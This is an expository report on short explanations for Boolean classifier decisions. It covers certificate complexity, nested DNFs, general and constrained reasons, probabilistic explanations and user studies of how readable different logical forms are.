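Negating a k-DNF for the rejected applicants gives a CNF for the admitted applicants, and each clause of that CNF has at most k literals. So a classifier meets the criterion if it has a DNF with short terms and a CNF with short clauses, however many terms and clauses they contain. The admissions classifier has a DNF whose terms all have three literals and a CNF whose clauses have two or three, so three features are enough to explain any of its 32 decisions. Two features are not enough, because all six of its prime implicants have three literals.

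### Three small classifiers

The classifier **"if x then y, else z"** has the DNF (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z) for acceptance and (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬z) for rejection. Two features are enough to explain any decision, and no single feature value determines the outcome, so k = 2.

**The AND of n features** accepts an applicant only if she has all of them. A rejected applicant lacks at least one feature, and any one missing feature is enough to explain her rejection. An accepted applicant's only sufficient reason lists all n features. The criterion therefore gives k = n, although only one of the 2ⁿ possible applicants needs an explanation longer than one feature.

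For parity, as we saw, each feature is a necessary reason by itself, and the only sufficient reason contains all n features. So k = n here too, but now for every input.

Short necessary reasons for every input therefore don't imply short sufficient ones, but Cooper and colleagues show that the converse holds. Suppose Luna is admitted and somebody else's rejection has a sufficient reason with at most k features. If we change Luna's values for those features to match that person's, the classifier rejects her too. Some or all of these features therefore form a necessary reason for her admission.

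### Certificate complexity

The smallest k that meets the criterion is the classifier's *certificate complexity*, which was known long before anyone applied it to explanations. A *certificate* for an input is a set of its feature values that is enough to determine the decision. A sufficient reason is a certificate that no longer determines the decision if any value is removed. Each input has a smallest certificate size, and the certificate complexity is the largest of these sizes over all inputs.

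Let C₁ be the largest number of features needed to explain any acceptance, and C₀ the largest number needed to explain any rejection. Beame and Birnbaum (2008), in *Decision Trees, Certificate Complexity, and Håstad's Switching Lemma*, note that C₁ is the smallest possible length of the longest term in a DNF for the classifier, and C₀ is the smallest possible length of the longest clause in a CNF for it. For the AND of n features, C₁ is n and C₀ is 1.

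Certificate complexity is a worst-case measure. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) also defines an average over all inputs, which is about 1.00002 for the AND of 20 features, compared with a worst case of 20. However, the average weights every combination of features equally, and actual applicants may be far from evenly spread across those combinations.

### From short explanations to a tree

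In a decision tree of depth d, the features on an applicant's path explain the decision, and there are at most d of them. So the certificate complexity k is at most the depth of the shallowest tree. That depth is also at most k², though this is less obvious.

We start from the two k-DNFs. Every admission term contradicts every rejection term on at least one feature, since otherwise an applicant could satisfy both. The tree then works in rounds:

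1. Choose an admission term that the answers so far don't contradict, and test all its features that are still unknown. This takes at most k tests.
2. If the applicant satisfies the whole term, admit her.
3. If not, look at the rejection terms. Each of them contradicts the chosen term on a feature that the tree has just tested. Either the applicant's value rules the rejection term out, or it satisfies one of the term's literals, which leaves the term at least one literal shorter.

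The third step also works in later rounds. Among the terms still possible, each admission term must contradict each rejection term on a feature that is still unknown, because otherwise somebody could satisfy both. The rejection terms start with at most k literals, so after k rounds each has been ruled out or fully satisfied, and the decision is known. The procedure therefore takes at most k rounds of at most k tests each.

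For Luna, suppose that the first term is e ∧ f ∧ g. She has e and g but not f. The rejection terms are

(¬e ∧ ¬g), (¬e ∧ ¬r), (¬e ∧ ¬w), (¬f ∧ ¬r) and (f ∧ ¬g ∧ ¬w).

Her answers rule out all of them except ¬f ∧ ¬r, which simplifies to ¬r. The admission term e ∧ ¬f ∧ r simplifies to r. In the next round the tree tests r. She has r, so the tree admits her after four tests.

Beame and Birnbaum's version of the proof gives the sharper bound C₀ · C₁. For the AND of n features, this bound is n, which is exact, while k² is n². *Quadratically Tight Relations for Randomized Query Complexity* (2017) credits the method to several independent discoveries between 1987 and 1990. In work on explanation, *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses the same shortening of the opposite terms to show that fixing one certificate after another makes a classifier constant after at most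 2k rounds.

Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, compare certificates to the short proofs that define NP and coNP, and shallow trees to P. If both answers have short certificates, the function has a shallow tree. So for decision trees, P equals the overlap of NP and coNP, which nobody has proved for ordinary computation.

The bound k² is the best possible in general. Suppose an office accepts anyone who brings all k documents from at least one of k separate sets. Explaining an acceptance takes k features, and so does explaining a rejection, which requires a missing document from each set. But for any tree, some sequence of answers forces it to test all k² documents. Each answer is "yes" unless the document is the last untested one in its set, in which case the answer is "no". The outcome then stays undecided until the final test. With k = 2, the rule is (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), and every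 tree for it has depth at least four.

The admissions classifier falls in between. Its certificate complexity is three, and the tree we used for Luna has depth four. No tree of depth three can represent this classifier. Whichever feature the tree tests first, one of the two answers leaves a rule that depends on all four remaining features, and the two levels left can test at most three.

### What the bound says about the size of the tree

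A tree of depth k² has at most 2^(k²) leaves, no matter how many features the data has. But this limit grows quickly with k, from 512 leaves for k = 3 to almost 69 billion for k = 6.

A tree can have far fewer leaves than the depth bound allows. For the office with three sets of three documents, a tree can check one set at a time and move to the next as soon as a document is missing. This tree has depth nine but only 40 leaves. The depth bound also doesn't guarantee a small tree. If k grows like log₂ n, it allows n^(log₂ n) leaves, which is quasi-polynomial. Having few terms in the DNFs of both classes doesn't guarantee a tree of polynomial size either, because for some functions the smallest tree grows faster than any polynomial in the total number of terms.

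For DNFs, Cooper and colleagues prove a much lower limit: a classifier that meets the criterion has a k-DNF with at most kᵏ terms. Take all the sufficient reasons for admission with at most k features, and one rejection term. Every reason on this list contradicts the rejection term, which has at most k literals, so at least one of those literals contradicts 1/k of the list or more. Its opposite therefore appears in at least 1/k of the reasons. We fix that opposite literal, keep only the reasons that contain it, and repeat the argument. After k rounds we have k literals that appear together in at least 1/kᵏ of the original list. Since no reason has more than k literals, only one can contain all of them, and the list has at most kᵏ entries. (If the fixed literals guarantee admission before the last round, only one minimal reason can contain them, and we can stop early.)

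| k | Depth of tree, at most | Leaves of tree, at most | Terms of DNF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 36 | 68,719,476,736 | 46,656 |

Some classifiers need all kᵏ terms. If an office has six requirements and accepts any of six documents for each, the DNF for accepted applicants has 6⁶ = 46,656 terms, and a decision tree needs at least that many "accept" leaves.

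### Short explanations of a long model

A short explanation for each decision doesn't make the model short. An applicant may be satisfied with the six features that explain her decision, but an auditor who wants to know how the classifier treats everybody has to read all of it. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures of Boolean functions* (2020) notes that a decision tree of depth d can depend on as many as 2^d − 1 features, one for each test. A tree of depth ten may therefore use 1,023 features, even though no decision needs more than ten to explain it.

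The kᵏ bound resolves this objection only for very small k. It implies that 2kᵏ explanations are enough to give every possible applicant one that applies to her. That is eight explanations when k = 2, few enough for a person to read them all, but 93,312 when k = 6.

The criterion also guarantees only one short reason per decision, and there may be many long ones. The tree of depth seven from our earlier example has more than ten trillion sufficient reasons for a single decision, but by the same bound, at most 823,543 of them have seven features or fewer.

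### Nested DNFs

Cooper and colleagues looked for models that meet the criterion but aren't shallow trees, and proposed the *nested k-DNF*. It is built from a table of literals with k rows and k columns. Each term consists of some number of literals from the left end of each row, at most k in total, and the model is an OR of such terms.

The admissions classifier is a nested 3-DNF, as this table shows:

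| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | f | g |
| 2 | ¬f | r | w |
| 3 | w | r | g |

The term e ∧ f ∧ g is all of row 1. The term e ∧ f ∧ w combines two literals of row 1 with one of row 3, and e ∧ ¬f ∧ r combines one literal of row 1 with two of row 2. Row 3 gives g ∧ r ∧ w.

Acceptances have short explanations because no term has more than k literals. Rejections do too, because terms must take literals from a row starting from the left. A rejected applicant must contradict every term, so consider a minimal set of her features that does this. For each feature in this set, there is a term that no other feature in the set contradicts, since otherwise we could drop the feature. Suppose two features contradict their terms at literals from the same row. One of these terms takes at least as many literals from that row as the other, so it contains both literals and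 both features contradict it, which is impossible. The features therefore belong to different rows, and since there are only k rows, the set has at most k features.

We can also use this to write the DNF for the rejected class, by choosing at most one literal from each row and checking whether their opposites contradict every term. There are (k + 1)ᵏ choices, or 625 for k = 4. As we saw, having a DNF for each class makes explanations quick to find.

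Nested k-DNFs and trees of depth k can each express some functions that the other can't. Every k-DNF with at most k terms is nested, including the office rule that requires a tree of depth k². But a nested k-DNF can use at most k² features, far fewer than a tree of depth k can use when k is large. Some classifiers have a short explanation for every input but can't be written in either form. In a majority vote over 21 features, any 11 features that agree explain the decision, but a tree needs depth 21 and no nested 11-DNF can express the rule.

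The paper also proves that there are more nested k-DNFs than trees of depth k if the number of features lies between k² and an upper limit. But for k below 7, this limit is smaller than k², so the theorem doesn't cover any value of k in the paper's experiments.

### Learning them from data

The learning program builds the table row by row. At each position it picks the literal that, together with those to its left, covers the largest surplus of positive over negative training examples, with a preference for literals that other rows don't use. It then considers the possible terms from longest to shortest. It keeps a term if most of the examples the term newly covers are positive, or if the term covers at least one positive example and no negative ones. Finally, it removes redundant terms.

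In a first test on the rule (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), the program recovered both terms exactly. CART, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, needed a tree of depth four.

Cooper and colleagues then compared the two methods on 11 public datasets with 11 to 68 yes-or-no features. The datasets ranged from 122 to 6,167 examples. Because the negation of a nested k-DNF need not be nested, they also trained a model for the opposite class. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

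| k | Accuracy, tree | Accuracy, nested DNF | Accuracy, nested DNF for opposite class | Leaves of tree | Terms of nested DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 84.5% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 85.9% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 87.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 26.8 | 7.1 |

The paper describes the accuracies as comparable, which is fair for k = 2 and k = 3, but trees gain more from each further level and lead by three to four points by k = 6. Even if we pick whichever nested DNF did better on each test set, which biases the comparison in their favor, their average at k = 6 is only 85.3 percent. The results also vary a lot between datasets. At k = 6, the tree scored 92 percent on tic-tac-toe positions and the better nested DNF scored 79, while on Monks-1, an artificial dataset, the nested DNF scored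 91 and the tree 83.

The nested DNFs are much smaller, but the comparison favours them somewhat because the terms describe only one class, while the leaves cover both. Both kinds of model guarantee explanations of at most k features. The paper doesn't measure their actual lengths, so it doesn't show which model gives shorter explanations in practice.

Part of the accuracy gap may come from the simple learning program, whose results varied between runs. *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs* (Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault, 2026) replaces that program with a SAT solver and a formally verified encoding of the learning problem. It reports that the resulting nested DNFs are as accurate as random forests.

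## Do richer conditions or permitted errors make explanations shorter?

In a majority vote over 21 features, no decision has a sufficient reason with fewer than 11 features. This minimum assumes that an explanation lists single feature values, covers every combination of the other features and is never wrong. Relaxing these assumptions shortens explanations a lot in some cases and not at all in others.

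### Conditions that allow several values

Ordinary reasons can mislead when a feature has more than two values. In the earlier example of an admissions graph, one necessary reason for an applicant's rejection was

medium GPA ∨ failed essay.

But as Darwiche and Ji showed, changing both features gets her in only if her new GPA is high.

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, therefore allow a literal to list several values. The necessary reason becomes

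low or medium GPA ∨ failed essay,

and the only way to violate it is to have a high GPA and pass the essay, which works. One of her sufficient reasons changes too, from "SAT below 1450, medium GPA, failed interview" to "SAT below 1450, low or medium GPA, failed interview". The original was correct, but it suggested that there was something special about a medium GPA.

A *general sufficient reason* is a term that the instance satisfies and that guarantees the decision. Its literals cannot allow any further value without losing the guarantee.

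A *general necessary reason* is a clause in which the instance satisfies every literal. Changing only the features in the clause so that all its literals become false always changes the decision, whichever new values we choose. The literals must allow as few values as possible, so that the clause covers as many of these changes as possible.

Both definitions have one more condition: no other term or clause that meets these requirements may use only some of the same features.

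Ji and Darwiche's main example is a classifier that judges whether patients are susceptible to a disease. For patients aged 55 or over, its answers are:

| Blood type | Underweight | Normal weight | Overweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| AB | yes | no | yes |
| O | no | no | yes |

Susan is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight, so her answer is yes. If she were younger, it would be no. Her ordinary sufficient reasons are "55 or over, type A" and "55 or over, overweight". The general ones are

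- 55 or over ∧ type A or B
- 55 or over ∧ overweight.

The table also shows why the definition restricts the features. The term "55 or over ∧ type A, B or AB ∧ under- or overweight" guarantees a yes, and we can't allow any further value without losing that guarantee. But it uses three of Susan's features, when her age and blood type alone are enough. Ji and Darwiche note that an earlier definition by Choi and colleagues (2020) didn't exclude such terms.

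General reasons aren't shorter than ordinary ones. Ji and Darwiche prove that every general sufficient reason uses the same features as some ordinary one, and vice versa. There aren't fewer of them either, since one ordinary reason can correspond to several general ones. Susan has two ordinary necessary reasons, "55 or over" and "type A ∨ overweight", but three general ones:

- 55 or over
- type A, B or AB ∨ overweight
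- type A or B ∨ under- or overweight.

The general reasons are more informative than the ordinary one. Of the six ways to change both Susan's blood type and her weight, three change the decision, and only the general reasons identify which three.

The difference can be larger for numeric features, which decision trees divide into intervals. Suppose a tree splits age at 25, 40 and 60, and good grades guarantee admission for anyone over 40. The ordinary reason for admitting a 45-year-old with good grades includes "between 40 and 60", and any further threshold in that range would narrow it. The general reason includes "over 40".

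### Computing general reasons

To find these reasons, Ji and Darwiche replace the complete reason with a weaker formula, the *general reason*. A patient satisfies it if the classifier's answer for her is yes and stays yes whichever of her features we set to Susan's values. For a class formula D and one of Susan's values x, the operation is

D ∧ (D|x),

and we repeat it for each of her features. If every feature has two values, the result is equivalent to the complete reason, because the only way to change a feature on which a patient differs from Susan is to make it match.

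For a decision graph, we can build the general reason directly. At a node that tests X, we take the result for the branch that the instance follows. For every other branch, we write (the branch's result OR a literal that allows all values of X outside that branch). We then join all of these by AND. Suppose a tree tests age, blood type and weight in that order, and always answers no for patients under 55. For Susan, we get

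55 or over ∧ (type A, B or O ∨ under- or overweight) ∧ (type A, B or AB ∨ overweight).

The first bracket comes from the branch for type AB, where only normal weight leads to a no. The second comes from the branch for type O.

The algorithm finds the general sufficient reasons by multiplying this formula out from the leaves upwards and deleting terms that others make redundant. The two brackets give three terms: "type A or B", "overweight", and "type A, B or AB ∧ under- or overweight". The third uses all the features of "type A or B" plus weight, so the algorithm deletes it immediately. This is safe because weight appears nowhere else in the formula. If it did, "type A or B" might later gain a condition on weight too, and would no longer use fewer features than the deleted term.

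To find the general necessary reasons, we need a form of *resolution*. It combines two clauses by keeping only the values of one feature that both clauses allow and joining everything else with OR. Resolving the two brackets on blood type gives "type A or B ∨ under- or overweight". This new clause makes the first bracket redundant and completes Susan's list of three.

For a decision graph, the general reason takes only linear time to compute, but the lists can still be exponentially long, because they can already be that long in the special case where every feature has two values. We can test whether a complete reason is valid by setting all its literals to false, but this doesn't work for general reasons, where literals such as "type A or B" and "type A, AB or O" can't both be false. If we use such pairs in place of x and ¬x, we can turn any DNF into a general reason that is valid exactly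 when the DNF is. Testing validity is therefore coNP-complete again, at least for general reasons that don't come from a decision graph.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

An ordinary sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) treats the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a reason only has to guarantee the decision for the possible ones.

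In their example, a company shortlists graduates who have taken certain courses: probability (p), logic (l), artificial intelligence (a) and knowledge representation (k). Its classifier accepts

(k ∧ l) ∨ (k ∧ p) ∨ (¬l ∧ p ∧ a).

The decision for a graduate who took all four courses (a, k, l and p) has two sufficient reasons, k ∧ l and k ∧ p. But the university requires every student to take p or l, allows a only after p, and allows k only after a or l. Anyone who took k therefore also took l or p, so k alone is enough.

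Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a reason that takes the constraint into account, so the shortest reason never gets longer and can get much shorter. For example, if a classifier requires n features and any input with the first feature also has the others, a reason with n literals shrinks to one literal.

If κ is the constraint and φ the class formula, these reasons are the ordinary sufficient reasons of ¬κ ∨ φ. Using κ ∧ φ instead, which counts impossible inputs as rejected, would make each reason longer, because it would also have to imply that the input is possible.

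Gorji and Rubin tested their method on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, using data on 6,945 patients. They encoded age group, which has seven categories, as seven yes-or-no features, and did the same for four other variables. The constraint is that exactly one feature in each set is true. For one input, the path through the tree has five literals, and the ordinary sufficient reason has four:

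not age group 6 ∧ not age group 7 ∧ motor category 5 ∧ pupil category 1.

With the constraint, there is also a reason with three literals, which has "age group 1" in place of the first two. With κ ∧ φ, a reason would have to fix all 25 yes-or-no features that encode categories.

The three-literal reason is shorter but covers only one age group instead of five. In Ji and Darwiche's notation, "age groups 1 to 5" is a single literal, so both reasons would have three literals. Some of the reduction in length therefore only removes literals that the encoding added.

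The paper also compares the lengths of the shortest reasons for 5,440 inputs that have none with one or two literals:

| Literals in shortest reason | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

This is a clear improvement, but these are only 5 percent of the 109,120 inputs considered. The others had very short reasons already.

More complicated constraints can produce surprising reasons. Gorji and Rubin trained a tree to recognise finished games of tic-tac-toe that X has won, then added the constraint that players take turns. One reason for a winning board is that three particular squares are empty and O has a particular corner, and it doesn't mention any X. This reason is correct because O can't have three in a row on such a board and a draw would fill every square, but a reader has to know the rules and work this out.

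Constraints can also hide bias. Suppose applicants attend a private school if and only if they come from a rich hometown. We could then replace "rich hometown" with "private school" in any of Luna's sufficient reasons. Her admission would no longer seem to depend on her hometown, even though the classifier uses it. If an applicant doesn't fit this pattern, or a clerk enters the data incorrectly, the guarantee doesn't cover that input.

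How hard these reasons are to compute depends on the form. If κ and φ are OBDDs with the same variable order, we can build ¬κ ∨ φ in polynomial time. With a CNF constraint, explaining even a classifier that depends on a single feature s can be hard. Suppose we take any CNF α, add s to every clause, and use the result as the constraint. Every applicant with s is possible, and the classifier admits her. The empty term explains her admission exactly when no applicant without s is possible, that is, when α is inconsistent. A fast method for finding one reason would therefore decide whether α is consistent, which is an NP-complete problem.

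### Equalities between features

A condition can also compare two features, as in "the two signatures match". Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) use such comparisons to describe a whole class in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*. A *global necessary reason* is a condition that every input in the class satisfies. In their paper, it is a conjunction whose parts each give the value of a yes-or-no feature or state that two features are equal or different.

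An equality is a limited kind of disjunction, since v₁ = v₂ means that both features are true or both are false. Calautti and colleagues don't allow arbitrary disjunctions. An arbitrary disjunction could describe any class exactly by listing all its inputs, but the list could be exponentially long and hard to understand.

Equalities save little space compared with a CNF, because v₁ = v₂ is equivalent to the two clauses (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ v₂). They can save a great deal compared with a DNF, which needs more than a million terms to express twenty equalities between separate pairs of features.

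The restricted language also makes the strongest necessary condition easy to define. If two conditions are necessary, so is their conjunction. We can therefore test each comparison separately and take the conjunction of those that pass. With n features, there are only on the order of n² comparisons.

The difficulty of each test depends on the classifier. A *perceptron* compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. To test v₁ = v₂, we make the two features differ and give every other feature the value that most favours the class. If no such input is in the class, the equality is necessary. For a decision tree, we check whether every path to a leaf of the class guarantees the equality. For a *multilayer perceptron*, a neural network with several layers, no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP, because the network can represent any formula.

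| Classifier | Is the condition necessary? | Is it the strongest necessary one? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | in L | in L |
| Decision tree | in L | in L |
| Binary decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | DP-complete |

L contains the questions that a computer can answer with logarithmic memory, and NL contains those it can answer with the same amount of memory if it is also allowed to guess. Both lie inside P, so we can find the strongest condition in polynomial time for the first three kinds of classifier. Each question in DP combines one from NP with one from coNP. For multilayer perceptrons, Calautti and colleagues suggest using a SAT solver.

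Even the strongest condition may contain no information. In the admissions classifier, no feature has the same value for everyone admitted, and any two features are equal for some admitted applicants and different for others. The strongest condition in this language is therefore the empty one, which all 32 possible applicants satisfy.

Short clauses do much better here. Everyone admitted satisfies e ∨ g, e ∨ r, e ∨ w and f ∨ r, and the classifier admits 12 of the 14 applicants who satisfy all four. There are only on the order of n² clauses with two literals, and each is quick to test on a decision tree. Banning all disjunctions is stricter than necessary, because it excludes these useful clauses along with the unreadable lists.

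### Does a nested formula help with one decision?

Nesting can make a class formula much shorter, but it doesn't shorten the explanation of a single decision. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Explainability via Short Formulas*, where they look for the smallest formula of any shape that is true of the input and guarantees the decision.

Suppose that the input satisfies some formula θ, and that θ guarantees the decision. We can rewrite θ as an OR of terms that each fix all the features in θ. The input satisfies exactly one of these terms, and this term also guarantees the decision. It mentions each feature only once, so it has no more literals than θ. Jaakkola and colleagues also count connectives and negations, but they show that the result still holds if we collect the negated features under a single NOT. A nested formula such as Luna's complete reason is useful for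 covering all her reasons at once, but if we only want to justify her admission, one term is at least as short.

Finding the shortest term is hard, because deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

For a CNF and an accepted input, the question is only NP-complete, because checking a term is quick. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that it is still hard by taking a graph and writing one clause for each point, which requires that point or one of its neighbours to be true. If the input makes every point true, the shortest explanation is a smallest *dominating set*, a set where every point of the graph is either in the set or next to a point in it. Finding such a set is a well-known hard problem. The question is also NP-complete for a DNF and a rejected input.

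Their experiments show a similar difference between inputs that satisfy the formula and inputs that don't. They wrote the dominating set problem as a CNF and used a solver to find the smallest explanations. They tested graphs with 100 to 550 points for satisfying inputs and 10 to 50 points for the others, where the solver could handle only far smaller graphs. Running times grew roughly exponentially in both cases.

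The explanations can be very short. Jaakkola and colleagues also took solutions to the puzzle of placing n queens on an n by n board so that none attacks another, then moved one queen to a wrong row. Even on boards with 24 queens, the smallest explanation of the failure was always either one misplaced queen or two queens that attack each other.

### Explanations that are usually right

We can often shorten an explanation if we allow exceptions. Luna passed the exam (e) and comes from a rich hometown (r). The classifier admits seven of the eight possible applicants with those two features. The exception is a first-time applicant with neither good grades nor work experience. If all combinations of features are equally common, e ∧ r gives an 87.5 percent probability of admission, while guaranteeing admission requires three features. Passing the exam alone gives a probability of 62.5 percent.

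The saving is larger for the majority vote over 21 features. If the features that we leave out are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, the probabilities are:

| Features in the explanation | Probability that the decision stays the same |
|---|---|
| 3 | 76.0% |
| 5 | 89.5% |
| 6 | 94.1% |
| 8 | 98.9% |
| 11 | 100% |

But if a classifier requires all 20 features, omitting one from the explanation leaves only a 50 percent probability that the decision stays the same, so allowing a few exceptions doesn't shorten the explanation.

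These figures also depend on who applies. If half of the real applicants with e and r are first-time applicants with neither good grades nor work experience, then e ∧ r is right only half the time. An exact sufficient reason, by contrast, holds for any mix of applicants.

Checking an exact probability means counting models, which is quick for a d-DNNF and hard for a CNF or DNF. It is much easier to estimate the probability by fixing the features in the explanation, drawing the others at random and running the classifier. About 18,500 trials are enough to get within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. This number doesn't depend on the classifier, so the method also works for neural networks that are too large to compile. However, sampling can miss rare exceptions, so it can't prove that an explanation always holds.

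Finding a minimal explanation becomes harder in one respect. With exact reasons, we could try to drop each feature once, because a feature that we had to keep stayed necessary. This is no longer true, since adding a feature can lower the probability. Suppose we want at least 60 percent for Luna and try her features in the order g, w, r, ¬f, e:

| Feature tried | What would remain | Probability | Result |
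|---|---|---|---|
| g | e ∧ ¬f ∧ r ∧ w | 100% | drop g |
| w | e ∧ ¬f ∧ r | 100% | drop w |
| r | e ∧ ¬f | 50% | keep r |
| ¬f | e ∧ r | 87.5% | drop ¬f |
| e | r | 56.25% | keep e |

We end with e ∧ r, although e alone would be enough. The shortest explanation isn't easier to find in general either, because with a threshold of 100 percent it is the shortest sufficient reason, which is hard to find even for a decision tree.

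Some black-box methods allow this kind of error. Gorji and Rubin point out that Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule, can give shorter explanations than sufficient reasons, but its rules may not guarantee the decision.

### Allowing errors in the class formula

Permitting errors can also shorten a formula for the whole classifier. The nested admissions formula has nine literals. The formula e ∧ (f ∨ r) has three and agrees with the classifier on 28 of the 32 possible applicants, while e alone agrees on 24.

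The four errors of e ∧ (f ∨ r) affect two kinds of applicants. The formula rejects applicants who failed the exam but have good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. It also accepts first-time applicants who passed the exam but have neither good grades nor work experience. An explanation based on the short formula would be false for these applicants, however accurate the formula is on average.

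In Cooper and colleagues' experiments on real data, the smallest decision trees were about seven percentage points less accurate than the largest. An office that decides with a small tree therefore makes more mistakes, but it can explain every decision exactly. If it decides with a larger model and presents the small tree as the explanation, some applicants will get an explanation that doesn't match their decision.

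## Which forms do people understand best?

An explanation that matches the decision exactly is still useless to an applicant who can't follow it. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish *representation languages*, which people can read and write with some ease, from *target compilation languages*, which must support fast computation. They count CNF as a representation language, as well as Horn clauses, especially when written as if-then rules. They consider the most powerful target languages unsuitable for people. However, they don't define readability formally, and they didn't test any of the forms on readers.

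Some researchers treat DNF as the readable form because each term looks like a rule. Cooper and colleagues assume that people easily understand an explanation if it is small enough, but Jaakkola and colleagues warn that short formulas can be hard to parse and suggest that normal forms may help. We need experiments to find out who is right.

### Eight versions of the same explanation

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested several of the forms on people. They simulated agents that drive on a highway, sort emergency patients by urgency or play chopsticks, a hand game that involves addition. For each action, a program produced a DNF describing when the agent takes it. For example, one car merges left when no vehicle is on its left and one is in front of it or on its right. This report calls such a DNF a class formula, as distinct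 from a reason for one decision.

They then rewrote each DNF as a CNF, a d-DNNF, an OBDD and a DNF whose terms exclude one another. Three more versions negated whole groups of conditions, as in "none of the following", which NNF doesn't allow.

The 25 participants, recruited at MIT, each answered 60 questions in about an hour. For each question, they saw a situation and an explanation written as an indented list, and decided whether the agent would act. Some agents were designed to behave badly, so that participants had to read the explanation instead of relying on common sense.

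Participants answered 92.6 percent of the questions correctly, took 32.5 seconds on average and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5. The table shows each factor's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (driving, triage or game) | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
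| Size of formula | 0.946 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Negated groups | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
| OR of terms, as in DNF | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| AND of clauses, as in CNF | 0.836 | 0.695 | 0.424 |
| Determinism | 0.502 | 0.698 | 0.513 |
| AND-decomposability | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.040 |
| Decision nodes, as in OBDD | 0.347 | 0.025 | 0.404 |

DNF had no significant advantage on any measure, although Booth and colleagues had expected people to do best with it. The domain mattered far more than the form. Seventeen participants called the hand game the hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic. The difficulty of checking a single condition can therefore matter more than how the conditions are joined.

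The evidence that form matters is weak. Participants were less accurate with negated groups, slower with decision nodes and more confident with AND-decomposable formulas. But the lower six rows contain 18 tests, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The p-values also don't measure the size of each effect in seconds or percentage points.

Participants in the study made only about 110 mistakes in 1,500 answers, too few to rank the eight forms by accuracy or to prove that they are equally readable. A large difference between the forms seems unlikely for formulas of the size tested, but a modest one is still possible.

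### Equal size is a big assumption

The statistical analysis treats size as a separate factor, so it compares forms as if their formulas were equally long, but in practice their lengths often differ. The office that has 20 requirements and accepts either of two documents for each can print its rule as 20 clauses or as more than a million terms. A reader will prefer the clauses, even if a clause is no easier to read than a term.

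Booth and colleagues saw the effect of length in their pilot studies. They had planned to include two more forms, one of which lists every input for which the agent acts, like our list of the 12 admissible applicants. Participants were unwilling to engage with either form, so the researchers dropped both from the main study.

### Is each term a rule?

How much work a DNF saves the reader depends on the answer. Suppose we want to check Luna's admission with the four-term DNF

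(e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w).

She doesn't satisfy the first two terms, but she satisfies the third, so we can stop there. If she didn't come from a rich hometown, we would have to find a false literal in each of the four terms to conclude that the classifier rejects her. With the five-clause CNF, we have to check every clause to confirm her admission, but one false clause, f ∨ r, would be enough to confirm the rejection.

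Many participants noticed this and said that the DNF let them stop early. Some added that the d-DNNF sometimes required even less checking. But for every agent that behaved well, Booth and colleagues showed each form once with an action the agent would take and once with one it wouldn't, and they didn't analyze the two cases separately. If DNF is quicker for "yes" and CNF for "no", these advantages could cancel out in the average. So we can't tell from the study which form is better for an applicant who already knows the decision.

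Reading a single term is a different task. If Luna's letter says that her exam result, grades and hometown guaranteed her admission, she only has to check three facts, but it is harder to draw the right conclusion from them. She might think that she would have been rejected with poor grades, which is false because e ∧ r ∧ w is also a sufficient reason. Participants in this study only judged whether a whole formula was true, so they never had to draw such a conclusion.

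### "None of" is hard

Booth and colleagues expected "none of" to cause less trouble than "not both of", because English has the word "nor" but no word "nand". In the interviews, however, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as hard, and only one named "not both of". Ten also complained about double negatives.

An NNF is probably easier to read because it would use "failed the exam and has poor grades" instead of "none of the following: passed the exam, has good grades".

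### What an extra line costs

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. The explanations were decision sets, in which each line has a condition in DNF and an output. They described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

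Participants performed three tasks: predicting a suitable recommendation (simulation), checking a given one (verification), and judging whether changing one observation would change the answer (counterfactual). The table shows the estimated difference in seconds per question. The ranges in the last two rows come from three separate experiments.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
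| One more item in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more appearance of the conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| One more recurring concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| Verification instead of simulation | +10.5 to +16.3 | +4.1 to +15.4 |
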